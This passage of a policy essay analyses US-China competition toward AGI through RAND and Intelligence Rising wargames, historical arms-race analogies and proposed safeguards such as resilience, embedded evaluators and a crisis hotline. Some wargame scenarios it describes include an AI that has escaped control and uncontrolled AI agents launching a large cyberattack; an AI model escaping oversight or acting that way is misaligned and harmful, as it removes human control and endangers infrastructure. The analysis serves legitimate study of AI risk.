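In the usual format, which Predd and colleagues describe, between 10 and 16 people meet for two hours without preparation. They play the president's cabinet-level security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis, they debate what to recommend, and then a second briefing advances the scenario. Players represent the interests of their office but do not have to imitate anyone who has held it.

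RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times and published the results in October 2025. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says its system has reached what the company considers AGI and asks the government for support. The scenario is about a race more than a surprise, because the players learn of the Chinese programme at its start. The $200 billion is also less than a third of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026, so money alone would not put China ahead.

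The players first had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. Many then recommended investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. They also gave more serious thought to measures that could help American AI but make a crisis with China less stable.

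Players who worried mainly about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. This fits the models in which a larger prize for coming first makes countries take more risks.

However, the link between belief and aggression may not be entirely causal. Everyone received the same scenario, so the players brought their own beliefs about AGI. A player who already distrusted China might have been quicker both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to recommend a tough response. RAND could test this by telling half of the groups that the advantage would last three months and the other half ten years.

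Cyber Surprise, which RAND also ran six times and published in March 2026, comes closer to a sudden breakthrough. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, describes the scenario. American intelligence learns that China has a system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software automatically. American agencies start to lose their long-standing secret access to Chinese networks, because China is repairing the flaws they relied on faster than ever before.

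During the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Taiwan suffers crippling disruption as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The attacks might also come from an AI that has escaped control or from a third party exploiting the confusion.

The players were very willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some raised the idea of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They feared a permanent shift in power and were prepared to risk retaliation to prevent it. Yet they had no reliable information about what the Chinese system could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

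The players experienced the commitment problem directly, but the scenario's design made escalation more likely. They had an asset that was about to vanish, an economy under attack and about a week of game time. They might have given much calmer advice if American access had disappeared over two years and no attacks had occurred. The exercise is good evidence that capable people can talk themselves into sabotage under these conditions, but weaker evidence of how often a real breakthrough would create such conditions.

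In four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players faced a massive cyberattack and learned only in the second turn that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. A government that retaliated against China before then would have attacked the wrong party. According to Predd and colleagues, players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI.

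Players in several of these exercises also complained that the government had no plan ready. Predd and colleagues later drew together 26 games in five scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and again listed the plans and capabilities that participants believed a government would need in advance.

### Intelligence Rising

Unlike RAND's players, who face a fixed story, players of the game Intelligence Rising create the story themselves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reports on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the United States and China, and two others play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent.

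In each turn, every team commits to its actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team can take two policy actions of any kind and divide its research effort among the branches of a "technology tree", which shows how some discoveries lead to others. Teams can keep their actions and research secret. A facilitator decides what happens, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. The most advanced technologies on the tree are AI systems that could transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds one, a dice roll usually helps decide whether it is safe.

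Races developed in most games. Companies told governments how much they valued safety but often neglected it internally. Governments mostly reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Teams hacked each other constantly and stole model weights or research secrets in nearly every game. One company signed a treaty that restricted dangerous research and then continued the research in secret.

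Two or more teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, sometimes after one of them had published a breakthrough or the facilitator had introduced it as an independent discovery. The models of leakage would predict this, but it is also partly a result of the rules. Each turn covers a long period, so a lead of several months could disappear within one turn, even though it might matter a great deal if research were moving fast.

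Races in the games often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. China tended to do this more often. Such attacks happened, for example, when the race had narrowed to two American companies that were neglecting safety. In other games the two governments negotiated near the end, but they usually ran out of time before agreeing on terms. Hasty agreements often collapsed into cyber or military conflict. Games went best when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and agreed on strict inspections.

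Running the games made Gruetzemacher and colleagues more worried about war. Their conclusions come from what three facilitators remembered, and those facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Patterns that matched what they already believed would have been easier to remember, and they could also push a game toward those patterns when they decided what an action achieved. They acknowledge most of these problems in the paper.

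### What role-play cannot show

In RAND's two scenarios about China, every player advises an American president. China's actions come from the script, so the exercises cannot show how Beijing would respond to sabotage or to an offer of talks. Players may find aggressive options more attractive when no opposing player can retaliate unexpectedly.

Intelligence Rising does have someone play China, but usually not a Chinese official. Most games with a known location took place in Britain (21), compared with 7 in the United States and none in China. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and the five conference games took place at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common. When such players have China attack a careless American company, this may reflect their own fear of unsafe AI more than the Chinese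 government's views.

Having software play the adversary does not solve this problem either. In *Red Kraken*, an exercise from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, members of Congress defended American infrastructure against an AI agent that played Beijing. They spread their defences across many targets, while the agent concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. This was a useful lesson about defence, but the agent's choices came from a model and its instructions, so they are not evidence of what Chinese leaders would want.

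Other countries would also see a breakthrough differently, since even an ally's victory could threaten a country that won't win the race itself. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises using RAND's method, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of their own cabinets. In Ottawa in March 2025, about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry discussed a future in which one actor controls the only superintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, identifies global tyranny as the danger in that future and recommends international cooperation to prevent it.

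The number of runs is also small. Even if all six groups in an exercise had recommended sabotage, the share of similar groups that would do so could be as low as about 61 percent, because at that rate six out of six would still happen 5 percent of the time. Predd and colleagues say they will need many more runs of a scenario before they can judge which policies are best. More runs would not remove the largest difference between an exercise and a real crisis, which is that an exercise ends after two hours and nobody dies. Knowing that people could die might make real leaders more cautious than the players, or fear might make them more reckless.

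### Where players and governments differ

Players and governments both respond to a rival's advance by building more at home. Players in Two Moonshots wanted investment and energy, much as the United States built reactors and missiles after 1949 and 1957. The players also could not tell what LING MAO was capable of, just as U.S. officials who believed in the missile gap misjudged the Soviet arsenal. Agreements come slowly in both exercises and history. The United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty to limit nuclear tests until 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet nuclear test and less than a year after they had nearly gone to war over Cuba.

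History and the exercises differ most clearly in the use of force. Players in Cyber Surprise and Intelligence Rising were often ready to sabotage or attack the leader, but the United States did not use its large advantage over the Soviet Union to attack the Soviet nuclear programme. In the early 1960s, when China was close to a bomb, the Kennedy and Johnson administrations both considered destroying Chinese nuclear facilities. Johnson decided against it, even though the United States had good warning, an identifiable target and a much weaker opponent. Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly predicted the Chinese test about two weeks before it took place in October 1964.

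These cases involved bombing, while RAND's players mostly talked about sabotage by computer, which is cheaper and easier to deny. Governments have shown less restraint about this kind of sabotage. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case only partly supports the players' advice. But it does suggest that the history of nuclear restraint is a poor guide to whether governments would covertly attack AI laboratories. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes a newer game, Breakwater, that studies when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force, but so far it offers only initial observations and hypotheses.

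The time available may explain more of the difference than the choice of weapon. Truman took more than four months after announcing the Soviet test to decide on the hydrogen bomb, which gave opponents time to make their case in writing. RAND's players had two hours to deal with a crisis that lasted about a week. Delay was also less dangerous for historical leaders, because a rival with one bomb needed years to build an arsenal. If AGI shortened those years to weeks, governments might behave more like the players than like Truman.

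The exercises also leave out most of domestic politics, which strongly influenced the real responses. Eisenhower knew more about Soviet missiles than the public did and wanted to do less, but he faced pressure from Congress, the press and an election to do more. RAND's players advise a president in private. Intelligence Rising includes American elections, but AI became the deciding issue in only a few games, near the end. A sudden Chinese breakthrough that wiped hundreds of billions of dollars from the stock market, as DeepSeek's did, would put a president under pressure that no exercise has reproduced.

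Mythos Preview came within weeks of the publication of Cyber Surprise and resembled its scenario with the roles reversed. An American company had the system that could find flaws very quickly, and its partners were repairing software used worldwide. Some of those repairs may have closed openings that Chinese intelligence agencies had been using. If so, officials in Beijing had to make a version of the choice RAND had given its American players, without knowing how far ahead the other side was.

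## Ways to prepare for a breakthrough nobody predicted

A government that fears a surprise can try to notice the danger sooner or cope with it better. In the earlier example of a cyber weapon, the leader's advantage lasted 17 months. It would have lasted 14 months if the rival had noticed the danger twice as fast, and 11 if the rival had countered it twice as fast. Stronger defences also help before anyone has noticed the danger, because a network with fewer flaws is harder to break into.

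### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make the most developed proposal of this kind in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever route the technology takes. It would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. The strategy would not slow AI development, and it does not depend on reaching AGI first.

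The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a country that could ride out an attack did not have to fire back at once. In a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compares the transition to AGI with the Cold War from the 1950s, when people feared a disarming surprise attack, to the late 1960s, when both superpowers had weapons that would survive one. Crises became less intense because leaders had more options. Frelinger adds that the system became better able to tolerate errors and misunderstandings. They liken AGI to unmapped rapids because governments have little control over how fast the technology develops and cannot see far ahead.

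Resilience could weaken the case for preventive war by reducing how much a country would lose if a rival made a breakthrough. In the earlier model of preventive war, a government that expected to lose everything did better to attack once it put the chance of a breakthrough above 22 percent. If resilience let the weaker country keep 30 percent of the stakes, it would do better to attack only above 56 percent. Two independent alarms, which raised the estimated chance to 50 percent, would no longer justify a war.

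Resilience may also be worth its cost in ordinary times. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. For example, if AI accidents permanently removed 1 percent of one country's output each year and 2 percent of another's, and the two were otherwise equal, the first country's output would be more than a fifth higher after 20 years.

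The main weakness of Rideout is that it assumes surviving the transition is enough. If AGI gave one country a decisive advantage, a rival that survived would still have to accept its terms. Frelinger and Mueller are betting that the first country's advantage will be smaller or shorter-lived. Fearon's arguments about nuclear weapons make this a reasonable bet, though they apply better to conquest than to economic dominance. Timing is also a problem, because the superpowers took more than a decade to make their arsenals survivable, and a takeoff lasting months would leave no time to start preparing.

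### A lead as insurance

Many people in Washington would rather the United States stay so far ahead that a rival's surprise breakthrough wouldn't matter. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. He also believes there would be no talks on AI if China were ahead, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

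A lead in computing power protects against some surprises. Suppose the United States has 16 times as much computing power as China, and China finds a method that is 10 times as efficient. China's effective computing power would be only 63 percent of America's. If the method were 100 times as efficient, China would be ahead by a factor of six. But if the method leaked, the United States could run it on 16 times as many chips and regain its lead. A lead in computing power therefore protects against small improvements and large ones that leak, but not against a large improvement that stays secret. It would also help little if AGI could run on as few chips as Byrnes expects.

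A country can prepare by looking for unlikely methods itself. CNAS advises Washington to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, and funding neglected approaches would be one way to do so. Most of this research would probably produce nothing, but a country that never looks for unfashionable methods cannot be the first to find one, however many data centres it has.

Staying ahead also creates friction. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later, President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated the two leaders' understandings, Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports. Trump himself acknowledged that China will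 make its own chips if the US withholds them.

### Plans written before the crisis

Events often force American presidents to drop their plans. The attacks of September 2001 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce commitments abroad, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upended the Biden administration's hope for predictable relations with Moscow. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) observe that officials could see many of the forces behind such events but mostly failed to plan for their most challenging results. They want national security leaders, including those who don't expect much from AI, to prepare for AI crises.

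A government can plan for a discovery that nobody has predicted, because its first tasks would be much the same whether China had found a new learning algorithm or automated its research. It would have to find out what the system could do, protect its own networks and decide what to tell Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that players in a RAND exercise wanted help with the same tasks: they gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, stronger infrastructure and a detailed response plan.

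A plan can also settle who has to agree before the government acts. Two Moonshots, by Predd and colleagues, describes players who were ready to bypass normal procedures. Officials could decide before a crisis which steps they can safely skip. For example, they might allow emergency repairs to networks without a cabinet meeting but still require two independent sources before any sabotage.

CNAS recommends rehearsing the harder decision of when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A rehearsal could reveal that the options are worse than they look, since sabotage cannot make researchers forget a method. But a finished plan can narrow the choices. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser asked his army to turn east against Russia alone, and his chief of staff said this was impossible because Germany's plan began with an attack on France.

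CNAS advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal a Chinese AGI. Either could shorten China's lead, as leaks do in the earlier model of a discovery race. But American spies would need to know whose work to copy, and Chinese laboratories are probably hard to infiltrate. Planning to steal would also make American complaints about theft by Chinese companies less persuasive.

### Seeing inside laboratories

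Dario Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally, which satellites and public tests cannot reveal. An evaluator at OpenAI might have known about the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem before the company announced it.

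This would be most useful against a surprise breakthrough in the United States. The pledges come from two American companies, so they give the American government no information about Chinese laboratories. They would reassure the Chinese government only if it trusted the evaluators and could learn what they had found. Even the American government would benefit only if evaluators were free to report an alarming result before the company was ready to publish it.

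More people would also know the secret. If 50 people know about a breakthrough and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of a leak within a year is 45 percent. Adding 20 equally discreet evaluators raises it to 57 percent. The added risk matters to the company, but it is probably acceptable to a government that would otherwise know nothing.

Efforts to track who controls how many advanced chips could extend further abroad, though this is harder than counting data centres inside China. Hindustan Times reports Institute for Progress estimates that, before the new restrictions, nearly a third of China's advanced computing power was likely to come from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Counting only legally acquired chips in China would therefore miss about 40 percent of the total.

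The November restrictions could reduce China's computing power, but they could also make this count harder. When a company rents chips abroad, the data centre's owner has records of it and may be willing to share them with American officials. If the company moved the same work to smuggled or Chinese-made chips at home, there would be no such records. Even a perfect count would not reveal a better method running on chips that analysts already knew about.

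### A cartel of states and companies

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe accept that inspectors cannot easily tell military AI from civilian AI, and propose making the two easier to distinguish. They suggest that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to set and enforce common standards. Military systems might carry watermarks that others could verify, run on distinct hardware or follow specific safety protocols.

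They argue that companies would have commercial reasons to join. Governments might help with the cost of compliance and pay more for systems that met the standards, while companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets. These incentives make the idea more practical than a treaty that depends on goodwill. It could also reduce false alarms, because fewer civilian projects would look like weapons.

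The cartel would help much less with an unexpected discovery. A watermark identifies a system in use but does not reveal a new method inside a laboratory. Commercial rewards keep a company in the cartel only while they exceed what it could gain by leaving, and a breakthrough might greatly increase that gain. The discovery might also come from a company that nobody had invited, since few people would have thought to include DeepSeek in 2024.

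China may not like the idea either. When a journalist asked on 16 November about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman said that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles in AI (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). Including China in the cartel would partly address this complaint. But Beijing wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), and a small group of powerful states and companies would be very different from that.

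### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China began to build a direct channel in 2026. China announced a dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May, but the United States did not immediately issue a similar statement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Both governments confirmed the dialogue after Xi visited Washington in September. They agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI.

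Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of US-China AI talks in September, and the governments set the next for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網. Bessent said beforehand that the two sides would share methods of testing advanced models and alert each other to serious incidents, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

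The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ more. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he gave no details, and the position was new for him, as he had argued that regulation would help China. China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention joint guardrails. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI alone.

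Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement Bessent described covers far more military operations, but neither government has explained what counts as human involvement or how anyone would check it.

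Ordinary military contacts have also grown. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communication in Washington in early November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that work on a memorandum about preventing accidents was going slowly. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in December. In a false alarm about AI, these contacts could matter more than the AI dialogue, because they involve people who would advise on whether to attack.

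### What a direct channel can do

A channel for governments to tell each other about AI incidents is more useful after an accident than after a breakthrough, because a government that has secretly made a major discovery has much less reason to use it. A government whose AI has escaped and is attacking foreign banks has good reason to tell the other side that it did not order the attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, such a message might have stopped players from blaming China.

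The channel could also help with false alarms if the two sides exchange evidence. In the earlier illustration, one alarm meant a 12.5 percent chance that a rival was close to AGI. The rival would deny this either way, so a denial alone should not change the estimate. But the rival could offer to show what its new chips are for. If 60 percent of innocent rivals would provide convincing proof and only 10 percent of guilty ones could fake it, proof would lower the chance to 2.3 percent and a refusal would raise it to 24 percent. Asking can therefore make matters worse, because an innocent country may refuse in order to protect its commercial secrets.

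McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He favours a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. His doubts are a good reason to demand verification, but a weaker reason to avoid a hotline, which costs little and can be useful to governments that distrust each other.

If Bessent is right that China talks only because it is behind, a Chinese breakthrough would remove China's reason to talk just when Washington most needed answers. The United States might also lose interest in talking if an American company pulled far ahead. Regular meetings between officials who know each other could make the talks harder to abandon, but they would not remove the temptation to do so.

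### Promises to share the benefits

Before any breakthrough, a country could also promise to share the benefits of AGI or limit what it does with the technology. If rivals believed this, they would be less afraid of coming second and have less reason to race or attack. The promise is easy to make, but rivals would find it hard to believe because a country with a larger breakthrough would have to give up more to keep it.

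Suppose a country promises others a tenth of its income from AGI, and breaking the promise would cost it $500 billion a year in lost trade. It gains by breaking the promise only if AGI earns it more than $5 trillion a year. A promise not to use AGI for certain military purposes may be even weaker, because the country could break it secretly and lose no trade.

Even an ally can be shut out of a breakthrough. Britain shared its early research on the atomic bomb with the United States and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project. In September 1944 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that full collaboration would continue after the war. Roosevelt died the following April, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the sharing, though many members had not known about the agreement. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

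The United States made a broader offer to the Soviet Union in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, it would give up its atomic bombs once an international system of control was working. Moscow wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to trust its promise to act later, and the talks failed.

A promise to share is more believable if the recipient gets something now that nobody can take back. In the earlier model, a rival's breakthrough raised its chance of winning a war from 50 to 95 percent, and no offer could prevent an attack. If sharing beforehand limited that chance to about 77 percent, a peaceful settlement would become possible. A country cannot share a discovery it has not yet made, but chips on the recipient's own territory might have this effect, since the recipient could use a new method as soon as it learned it. But the chips would also help a competitor to race,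 and American policy in late 2026 is moving away from such sharing.

### The approaches compared

The table sets each approach against a breakthrough that everyone can see, one that its discoverer hides, and a false alarm.

| Approach | Visible breakthrough | Hidden breakthrough | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Limits the damage while others catch up | Helps without any warning | Makes it safer to wait |
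| Staying ahead | Lets a country run a copied method on more chips | Covers only small improvements | May increase suspicion |
| Plans made in advance | Save time | Little help until someone notices | Help if they require checks before force |
| Embedded evaluators | Can confirm what the system does | Could reveal it at companies that admit them | Could reassure rivals who trust them |
| Computing-power accounting | Shows how widely the discoverer could use it | Misses a new method on known chips | Could explain unusual purchases |
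| AI cartel | Helps to identify military uses | Little help | Makes civilian projects look less threatening |
| Direct contact | Gives rivals a way to bargain | Little help if the discoverer stays silent | Helps if the sides exchange evidence |
| Promises to share | Help if the recipient already has something of value | Little help, since nobody knows what to claim | Make coming second less frightening |

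A hidden foreign breakthrough is the hardest case to prepare for. Resilience is the only approach in the table that helps in that case even without warning, luck or the rival's cooperation, which is a good reason to fund it first. But a determined opponent with much better AI could still find weaknesses the defenders missed.

Some of the other approaches conflict with each other. If Beijing knows that Washington is preparing to steal its best AI, it is unlikely to let foreign evaluators into Chinese laboratories. Resilience conflicts less with the other approaches, because repairing a bank's software threatens nobody. Protecting data centres is harder to reconcile with them, because the same measures would shield a secret bid for dominance from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.
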